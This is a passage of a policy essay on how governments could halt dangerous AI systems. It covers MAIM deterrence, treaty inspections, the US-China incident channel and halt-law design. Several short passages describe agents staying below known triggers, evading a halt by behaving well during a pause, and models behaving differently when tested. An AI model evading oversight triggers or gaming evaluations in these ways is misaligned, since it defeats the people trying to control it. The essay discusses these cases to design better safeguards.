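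The comparison is much weaker for measuring danger. Traders can see the S&P 500 every second, and a 7% fall is part of the event that the circuit breaker is meant to interrupt. AI has no agreed index of danger. Test scores measure what a model can do under particular conditions, and incident counts mostly describe harm that has already happened. Unusual network traffic is easy to measure, but a limit on it would miss an agent that did its damage through approved channels.

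An AI system might also learn to stay just below a known trigger. An agent could copy data in many small pieces, and a developer could split up a training run to avoid a size limit. Keeping the trigger secret would make this harder, but honest developers would then struggle to comply or plan for a halt. The Working Group, by contrast, thought traders benefited from a simple rule they all knew. A known trigger could also create a magnet effect. If a developer expected a long halt, it might rush to publish its model's weights, which no later order could recall.

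Automatic restarts are the most dangerous feature of trading halts to copy for AI systems. A trading halt gives people time to take in the news and place new orders, so the market has changed by the time it reopens. An AI agent that resumes after 15 minutes has the same weights and probably the same instructions, and it may continue what it was doing. An automatic restart makes sense if a check during the pause finds that the alarm was false. If the check is inconclusive, restarting on schedule would let an agent get past the safeguard by behaving well for 15 minutes.

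## Threats to halt another country's AI project

No country has accepted another's right to stop its AI projects, whereas a stock exchange can stop trading automatically because its members have accepted its rules. A government that wants to halt a foreign project therefore has to persuade, threaten or attack the country behind it. If that country has nuclear weapons, the invocation cost, *k*, could include a war.

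### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the great powers are already close to a standoff in which each can wreck the others' most advanced AI projects. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals couldn't rely on its promises, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance.

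The mildest measure is spying on the rival project. The next measures, in order of severity, are covert interference with training runs, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The strategy recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the plan's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think AI projects are easy targets for now, because data centres are large, hot and hard to hide underground, security at most companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. This could give one country an unbeatable lead. It could also cause a loss of control, so even that country's allies would have a reason to object.

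The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the nuclear case as a formula. A country strikes first only if it values victory at more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* is the chance that the first strike destroys the other side's weapons. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If *π* is 90%, a victory worth just over 12 justifies an attack. If *π* is 10%, it has to be worth 910. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make it sensible to wait.

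A country that waits in an AI race risks losing it. In the paper's model, the loser can't retaliate against the winner, and it also suffers if the winner loses control of its system. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to give countries another reason to hold back, since a rival would sabotage the project before anyone could win. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme because both act before the weapon exists.

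### Objections to MAIM

A threat of sabotage needs a trigger, or red line, that the other side can recognise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, accepts much of MAIM's account of the rivalry, but its *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and can't be monitored, and that the threats may not be credible. David Abecassis, a critic to whom Hendrycks and Khoja reply, adds that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond.

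Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most projections have recursion taking months or years. They also think a vague red line can work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. The example is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a company could hand over its research to AI gradually, with no single day on which it crossed the line.

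Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments would struggle to see how far a rival had got. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn that poor intelligence could prompt a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race itself, and say that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging inspections. However, letting inspectors into data centres also shows rivals what to attack, so a government may well refuse unless it already trusts those rivals.

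Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out several ways MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They doubt that a response would be as reliable, or that victims would always know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. They are right that the fear of losing a data centre can deter a government in this way, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to teach restraint, because a government that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, can't tell whether holding back would have prevented the attack.

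Dispersed computing would make sabotage even less reliable. A country could split its training across many sites and store copies of the weights elsewhere, so an attack on one site might set it back only a few weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such defences to be slow and expensive, which would at least delay the project. An attack might also lead a country to expand its project in secret, as Iraq did with its nuclear effort after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

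*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence might slow AI development for a while but probably wouldn't stop it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, governments would have only missile attacks left to threaten them with.

#### Pressure to strike early

A government that expects a rival's defences to improve has a reason to attack early. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's project is a mortal threat, and that it will know for certain in a year. An attack now would prevent 80% of the harm. If an attack in a year would prevent just as much, waiting would be better, because the government would avoid attacking a harmless project. But if the rival's improved defences would reduce that figure to 20%, attacking now is better whenever the harm at stake is more than 15 times the cost of the attack, even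 though nine out of ten such attacks would hit a harmless project.

MAIM would discourage countries from protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. Rivals could then wait before deciding whether to sabotage a project. But the projects would also be easier for criminals to steal from, because a company can't easily build defences that stop thieves without also stopping foreign saboteurs.

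#### What a rival gains by obeying

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a country may carry on despite the threat and hope its AI programme survives, because it loses much the same thing by abandoning the programme as by having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to direct the threat at especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that a country that gave up those methods would still have a programme to lose.

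Suppose a programme is worth 150 to a country if recursion succeeds, 70 without recursion, and nothing if a rival sabotages it. If the rival threatens sabotage unless the country gives up recursion, the country should comply when the chance of sabotage is above about 53%. If the rival demands that it give up the whole programme, the country should carry on unless sabotage is certain. The narrower demand is therefore much easier to enforce, if the rival can tell whether the country has complied.

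#### The risk of war

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja regard them as self-defence against a country seeking total dominance, and expect international norms to shift to reflect this view. Even if they do, the target might disagree and retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would already make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. An attack on a data centre during such a crisis could easily look like the start of that war.

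Much of this dispute depends on whether governments would attack each other's AI projects without MAIM. If they would, agreeing on warnings and limits beforehand should make the attacks less dangerous. Otherwise, announcing a policy of sabotage could create a new danger. There is little evidence either way, since no government is known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier training run.

The country in the lead can also reduce its rivals' reasons to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern an AI system's behaviour, and building hardware that keeps AI from having certain capabilities. A rival would need some way to verify either measure.

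### Halting by treaty

Under a treaty, a country would have agreed to the halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the number of computing operations a developer may use for training, because that number is relatively easy to define and measure. For models that predate the agreement, it would also limit modifications to 10²³ operations, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. People could keep using open-weight models, since it is too late to recall them.

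A fixed limit avoids some of the difficulty with MAIM's red lines, because nobody has to show that a particular project is an emergency, only that it is too big. But the limit also stops large projects that would have been safe. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a limit that is strict enough today may be too loose in a few years. The 2025 draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well. Inspectors would find this much harder to check, because a few people with a whiteboard can start work on a new method.

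*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. AI hardware would report how much computing it had done to national authorities and directly to the agency. The agency and its member countries would agree on limits, which would then become law in each country. Members would use export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that did not join.

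Reports would show the agency that a country had broken the limit, but they wouldn't stop the training. Expiring chip licences could stop it if the agency controlled them, though a great power might refuse to let foreign officials switch off its data centres. If each country controlled the licences for its own chips, the agency would have to persuade the government it suspected to stop the training.

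The voting rule matters just as much. If every member had to agree to a halt, the country running the dangerous project could veto it. A majority vote would remove the veto, but a powerful country that lost might leave the treaty and continue. The treaty could still help, because the country's departure would warn the other members that something was wrong.

Governments have accepted limits more readily than inspections. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could generally detect them from a distance. They left underground tests legal, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviet Union had offered up to three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

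### The inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members an unusually strong right to inspect each other. Any member can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the other country can't refuse. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can cancel the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

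Cancelling an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, and 11 members can prevent a cancellation by withholding theirs. If inspections instead needed approval from three-quarters of members, the same 11 could block every request. An AI treaty could use the convention's rule for inspections, and perhaps for short halts.

No country had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and none appears to have done so since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty in the convention's first five years, but never asked for one. Arms-control specialists have offered several explanations:

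- The accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site.
- The accused might move the evidence before inspectors arrived, and then claim that the inspection had cleared it.
- It might respond with a challenge of its own.
- The accuser might have to pay for the inspection if the council decided that it had abused the procedure.

Governments can also take milder steps before requesting a challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can ask the council to clarify a suspicious situation, and can request a special session of all the members if its doubts remain after 60 days. Some challenges may therefore have gone unused because diplomats settled the disputes privately. But governments plainly hadn't settled their dispute over Syria when the United States, Britain and France bombed its chemical weapons sites on 14 April 2018. They had not requested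 a challenge inspection, which *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues they should have done instead. Since officials didn't use the power even in this clear case, it looks nearly defunct.

The OPCW, the treaty's organisation, eventually accused Syria by another route. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that an OPCW investigation team found reasonable grounds to blame government forces for several attacks in March 2017, the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The finding came three years after the attacks, and the members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. An AI emergency would probably be over long before such a process finished.

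The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when its routine visits don't provide enough information. Romania invited one in 1992, after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the agency confirmed that his government had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. The IAEA's board reported this to the UN Security Council for information only. The new government had good reason to cooperate because the previous government had committed the offence.

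North Korea shows what can happen when a government has something to hide. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the inspection never took place. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the country's main nuclear complex, then negotiated a deal that froze plutonium production there. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

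The demand did some good, since the crisis that followed led to a freeze of about eight years. But it also gave North Korea a reason to leave, and the IAEA had no means of making it comply. A country that had secretly passed an AI limit could also respond to a demand by leaving. Still, eight years is a long time in AI, so even a freeze that eventually failed might be worth having.

### The US-China incident channel

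The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have so far agreed to talk. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the U.S. Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Neither government's official statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions stopping an AI system.

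The US and Chinese governments have left most details of their AI incident channel open. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. These thresholds differ, since an agent can break into a website without harming anyone. As late as 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen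 after an alert.

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. Even if both leaders agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the agreement would limit how armed forces use AI but wouldn't let either country halt the other's systems.

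An incident channel could still make a halt more effective. In the earlier example of a five-day attack, noticing it a day sooner prevented another 20% of the harm. If an American company's agents were breaking into Chinese hospitals, a prompt call from Beijing could alert American officials a day sooner. The call could also keep China from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate American attack. American officials would then have to make the company stop, and they have no law written for that purpose.

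A government may be reluctant to send an alert, because warning its rival about a runaway model means admitting that one of its companies has lost control, and may reveal what the model can do. It might prefer to say nothing and hope to contain the problem. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the relationship could support much more than the September agreement.

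Trump went further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or how they would apply. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

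## How design can keep a halt both usable and rare

A legislature can decide how hard a halt is to start, prolong and end in its own country, though it can't bind a rival country. Most of these choices change one of the quantities used so far: the invocation cost (*k*), the public cost (*C*), the developer's loss (*H*), the effectiveness of the halt (*e*) or the accuracy of the evidence.

| Design choice | Main effect |
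|---|---|
| Short first order, harder renewals | Lowers *k* at the start and raises it later |
| Graduated response | Lowers *C*, but often *e* too |
| Backup duties for critical users | Lowers *C* |
| Rehearsed and verified shutdowns | Raises *e* |
| Written evidence and notice | Improves accuracy and raises *k* slightly |
| Separating detection from decision | Improves accuracy |
| Published release conditions | Lowers *C* and *H* by shortening halts |
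| Compensation for false halts | Lowers *H* for careful developers, but may raise *k* |

### Cheap to start, hard to prolong

Officials usually have the least evidence at the start of an emergency, when a halt has also cost the public the least. If the $500 million public cost in the earlier example built up evenly over 30 days, the first three days would cost $50 million. It therefore makes sense to allow a short halt on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for a long one. American civil courts already do this. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but has to explain why the matter couldn't wait, and the order normally expires within 14 days.

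In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a more elaborate version for use after terrorist attacks. The emergency powers would mainly let the government detain suspects without the usual evidence. The government could use them on its own authority for one week, or two if the legislature wasn't sitting. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

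Ackerman expected these rising majorities to restrain a government from the beginning, because it would soon need the opposition's votes. Legislators who had supported the emergency at first could later vote to end it without looking weak. The opposition would also control the oversight committees and see every document, since a government that needed 80% of the votes would be tempted to hide its mistakes. Courts could also easily enforce a voting threshold. If a president carried on with 75 votes out of 100 when the law required 80, judges wouldn't have to decide whether the emergency was real.

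American law makes national emergencies easy to prolong. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to restore congressional oversight, according to the Cato Institute, and requires presidents to declare an emergency formally and name the powers they intend to use. But according to City Journal, a president can renew an emergency every year unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and the president can veto that resolution, so the support of about a third of either house is enough to keep the emergency going. In two polls cited by Weitzman (2021), 52% and 64% of respondents opposed President Trump's 2019 emergency over a border wall. Both houses voted to end it, but he vetoed the resolution. City Journal proposes instead that an emergency end after a year unless Congress votes to extend it.

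South Africa's constitution has a simpler form of Ackerman's rule. A state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, a simple majority can extend it by up to three months, and each later extension needs 60%. Ackerman called this a breakthrough, but noted that one party held almost two-thirds of the seats and could renew an emergency alone. During COVID-19, the government instead used a law that let a minister extend a "state of disaster" month by month without a vote in parliament, and the state of disaster lasted more than two years. Officials who find one power hard to prolong may use another, so an AI halt law would also have to stop them from using export controls for the same purpose.

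Ackerman's critics doubted that his system would calm anyone down. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, cited research suggesting that like-minded groups become more extreme as they deliberate, and that repeated votes and supermajority rules may make this worse. Ackerman replied that such research applied better to juries than to legislatures. Tribe and Gudridge also thought that politicians would find it hard not to declare an emergency once the label existed. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping centre, few politicians would want to tell the families that the attack wasn't serious enough to count as an emergency. After several apparent false alarms, the public might stop taking declarations seriously.

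Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that the problem Ackerman identified rules out his solution. For example, a legislature that panics as easily as Ackerman feared might never adopt his limits, or might repeal them when they mattered. This is a good reason to pass an AI halt law before an emergency, but it doesn't show that the limits would be useless once in place.

#### A version for AI

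Suppose a law let one official halt a system for 72 hours after signing a page that stated the trigger, the evidence and the measure. A panel of nine, appointed by both parties for fixed terms, could extend the halt for two weeks with five votes and for another two months with six. Each further two-month extension would need seven. All nine members would see the secret evidence. A small panel could examine one company's system faster than a legislature could, and with less risk to the company's trade secrets. The legislature could still vote on any halt that covered the whole industry.

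Two of Ackerman's choices don't suit AI. He would allow an emergency only after an actual attack, because security agencies always report serious threats and outsiders can't check their secret reports. But a halt loses much of its value if officials must wait until harm occurs, and a panel that reads the evidence within three days can do much of the checking that outsiders can't.

Ackerman also wanted emergencies to become more likely to end over time. That makes sense for detention, which does more damage the longer it lasts, but a halted model doesn't become safer just because time passes. Under the seven-vote rule, three panel members could put a dangerous system back on the market. Ackerman criticised Poland's constitution for a similar flaw, because it allows only one extension and then ends the emergency whatever is happening. For AI, a failed renewal vote could end the full halt but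 leave a milder restriction in place, which five members could renew.

### Milder steps

Tribe and Gudridge complained that the only codes in Ackerman's system were "green and red". A graduated response adds steps between them. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out an early version for AI in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), borrowing from how companies respond to cyberattacks. A developer could block certain users, limit how much they use a model, remove a capability, forbid some uses or shut the model down. *Deployment Corrections*, which didn't cover open-weight models, advised developers to keep control over access to their models, set up a team to plan these steps, and make sure in advance that customers accept them.

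Companies can already buy something similar for agents. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account. MuleSoft claims that a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

A milder step can be worthwhile even if it prevents less harm. Suppose that blocking one capability costs the public $25 million and prevents 60% of the $10 billion harm, while a full halt costs $500 million and prevents all of it. With *k* at $95 million for either, the average losses are:

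| Chance of an emergency | Do nothing | Block one capability | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $160 million | $595 million |
| 8% | $800 million | $440 million | $595 million |
| 30% | $3 billion | $1.32 billion | $595 million |

Blocking the capability is the best choice when the chance is between 2% and about 12%. Above that, a full halt prevents enough extra harm to justify its extra cost. Without this milder step, officials would have to wait until the chance reached 6% before acting.

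Offering a milder step than a halt is risky because officials may choose it to avoid a decision that frightens them. At a 50% chance of an emergency, blocking one capability instead of halting the system would add about $1.5 billion to the average loss. After the first 737 MAX crash, new flight-manual instructions let the FAA act without grounding the planes.

A law could require a full halt to follow automatically after a fixed time unless an official signed a statement that a milder step was working. This would help if officials could measure the result within hours, as when they block a known type of request. It would help much less if an agent could hide what it was doing, because the official might sign in good faith even though the step was failing. A severe enough trigger should therefore lead directly to a full halt.

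### Backup plans and rehearsals

Governments can also make a full halt less harmful by requiring critical users to prepare for one. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. American hospitals test their emergency generators every month. Governments could impose a similar duty for AI on hospitals, water companies and payment systems, and exempt small businesses.

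If such backups halved the public cost in the example, the threshold for a full halt would fall from about 6% to 3.5%. A developer would also gain less protection by making itself indispensable. The backup can be a manual process. A hospital that can go back to sorting referrals by hand for a week doesn't need software that switches models automatically.

Rehearsals mainly improve *e*, by finding the parts of a system that keep running during a halt. Suppose a rehearsal showed that a cloud partner's copies didn't stop, and that those copies would cause a fifth of the harm in an emergency. Fixing this would raise *e* from 0.8 to 1 and lower the threshold from 7.4% to 6%. American exchanges require important trading firms to take part in a test of the market-wide circuit breaker at least once a year and to confirm that they did.

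An independent inspector could choose the time of a halt drill, have the developer stop the model in one region, and check that the number of answers it gives and the electricity it uses there fall as expected. Users in that region would also learn whether their backups work. But the drill would interrupt paying customers, and a developer that expects it may prepare unusually well. Unannounced drills on a small share of traffic would reduce both problems.

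Officials need practice too. ControlAI says that governments have no infrastructure for responding to an AI crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States dealt with a similar weakness in 1959 by setting up CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the time critical reports took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Prepared channels can therefore save hours, though CRITIC only delivered warnings and didn't get anyone to act on them.

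### Evidence, and who judges it

Written evidence raises *k* a little but makes mistakes easier to find. Maldonado wants officials to give a developer written notice, a chance to respond and repair the fault, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. She bases this on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair. She would also require officials to show that the dangerous capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models. This test is useful because it makes officials estimate *e* before ordering a halt.

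Waiting for the developer to reply to a notice could be disastrous during a fast attack, so officials could send the notice together with a 72-hour halt order and hear the developer's answer while the system was off. A slow danger, such as a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, would leave time for the full procedure.

The people who judge the evidence shouldn't suffer if a halt proves inconvenient. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a hypothetical U.S. government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. One team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a different team would manage the risks. Either technical staff or the leadership could start an emergency pause. Staff would also have to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities required a pause, which would give the leaders time to prepare.

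Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1975 the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, has been independent of the FAA's parent department and able to criticise the FAA openly. The FAA can still ignore the board's advice, so the separation doesn't guarantee a prompt response. The two teams would also need separate sources of information, as independent monitors do.

### A published way back

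The FAA ended the 737 MAX grounding in November 2020 by publishing a list of what each aircraft needed before it could carry passengers again, including new software, a sensor test and a test flight. An order halting an AI system could similarly list the repairs the developer must make and who will check them. Customers could then plan for the halt, and the developer could start on the right repairs immediately. If lifting the halt later proved to be a mistake, the official who lifted it could show that the listed requirements had been met.

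Developers could game a published standard, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test was running. Officials could publish the standard but keep the test questions secret and change them often. This would work well against a developer that trains its model to pass known questions. It would work less well against a model that behaves differently when tested, because researchers have found that some models can often tell a test from real use. Checking how a system behaves during limited, monitored use would help, but it couldn't rule out that the system would behave differently once it had wider access.

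Published triggers have similar problems, since a developer or an agent may stay just below a known limit. A law could combine fixed limits with a broader power to act on unexpected evidence. Gaming the limits would then be less useful, though honest developers would be less sure what would trigger a halt.

### Paying for false halts

Compensating careful developers can strengthen deterrence when officials make mistakes. In the earlier example, the threat failed because the regulator also halted some careful developers, so carelessness saved $100 million but added only $80 million to a developer's expected loss. If careful developers were repaid all their losses, carelessness would add $120 million, and the threat would work. Repaying anything over half of their losses would be enough. This depends on investigators being able to work out afterwards who had been careful.

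Ackerman notes that Canada's Emergencies Act requires the government to compensate people harmed by its emergency measures. He wanted American security agencies to compensate innocent detainees from their own budgets, so that the agencies would have a reason to find and release innocent people quickly. He accepted that agency heads might expect Congress to cover some of the bill.

Compensation makes officials timid if the agency pays from the first day. If each false halt cost an agency $1 billion, its threshold would rise from about 6% to 14.5%, and it would no longer act on the single alarm that implied an 8% chance of an emergency. A levy on developers could instead pay for the first 72 hours, and the agency's budget could cover false halts that lasted longer. Ackerman's incentive would then apply to prolonging a halt, and officials would have little reason to hesitate before starting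 one.

### Two designs compared

The inspection game gives a rough idea of how these choices affect developers. With effectiveness added, the share of developers that are careless is

*v* = *k* / (*e* × *L* − *C*).

Suppose one design requires several agencies and a judge to agree before any halt, and has a *k* of $950 million. Another lets one official start a short halt, and has a *k* of $95 million. As before, *L* is $10 billion, *C* is $500 million and the regulator examines 5% of developers a year.

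| Design | *k* | *e* | Careless | Halted each year | Average loss per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to start | $950 million | 1 | 10% | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| Easy to start | $95 million | 1 | 1% | 0.05% | $100 million |
| Easy to start, less effective | $95 million | 0.5 | About 2% | 0.1% | $211 million |

The easier design produces fewer halts even if its milder measures prevent only half the harm, and would do so until *e* fell to about 15%. The comparison also favors the harder design because it leaves out the time several agencies and a judge would take to agree. If that delay cut the harder design's *e* to 0.5 as well, 21% of developers would be careless.

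These figures are illustrative, and the invented tenfold difference in *k* accounts for most of the result. The size of *L* matters almost as much. If carelessness led to disaster only one time in ten, the regulator would never use the harder design, as the earlier version of the game showed. In that case, if the easier design prevented only half the harm, a halt would save no more than it cost the public, so the regulator wouldn't use that design either. Milder steps and backups that cut *C* to $100 million would make the easier design worth using again, but 24% of developers would still be careless.

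The formula also assumes that examinations are accurate, that officials care about the public's losses and that nobody orders a halt for political reasons. The last assumption is the hardest of the three to accept when one official can start a halt alone.

### What a cheap start does to political abuse

Presidents have stretched emergency powers. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, accused President Trump of using a "fabricated" emergency to start a trade war that would cost Americans $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion in extra taxes over ten years. AI companies also have reason to worry. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

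The easier design can do less harm even if it is sometimes abused. A full-length false halt costs $2.5 billion in the example, including both the public cost and the developer's loss. The easier design would lose its advantage only if it caused about one extra false halt per developer every three years. This assumes that developers still expect careful conduct to protect them, and halts that punished a company for its politics would weaken that expectation.

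Rising majorities are a good defence against a long abusive halt, as long as officials can't reset the required majority by issuing a new order. To prevent this, Ackerman's rules would keep the requirement high after an emergency that had reached the 80% stage, and lower it only gradually. The AI version could require the panel's approval before any second order against the same system within a year.

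A time limit gives much less protection against threats to order a halt. An official could demand a favour in return for not ordering a 72-hour halt on the eve of a company's share sale, and the panel would never hear of it. Courts can punish such threats only if the company dares to complain.

Preventing officials from gaining by a halt would help more. In the Roman Republic, a consul who appointed a dictator for an emergency couldn't choose himself, so he had little reason to declare an emergency needlessly. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three centuries, none of whom stayed beyond the six-month limit. An AI law could similarly bar the official who orders a halt from negotiating the terms for lifting it, and limit those terms to repairing the danger named in the order. Under such a law, Commerce couldn't have obtained early access to Anthropic's future models as part of lifting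 the June order. An official who only wanted to hurt a company could still do so for three days.
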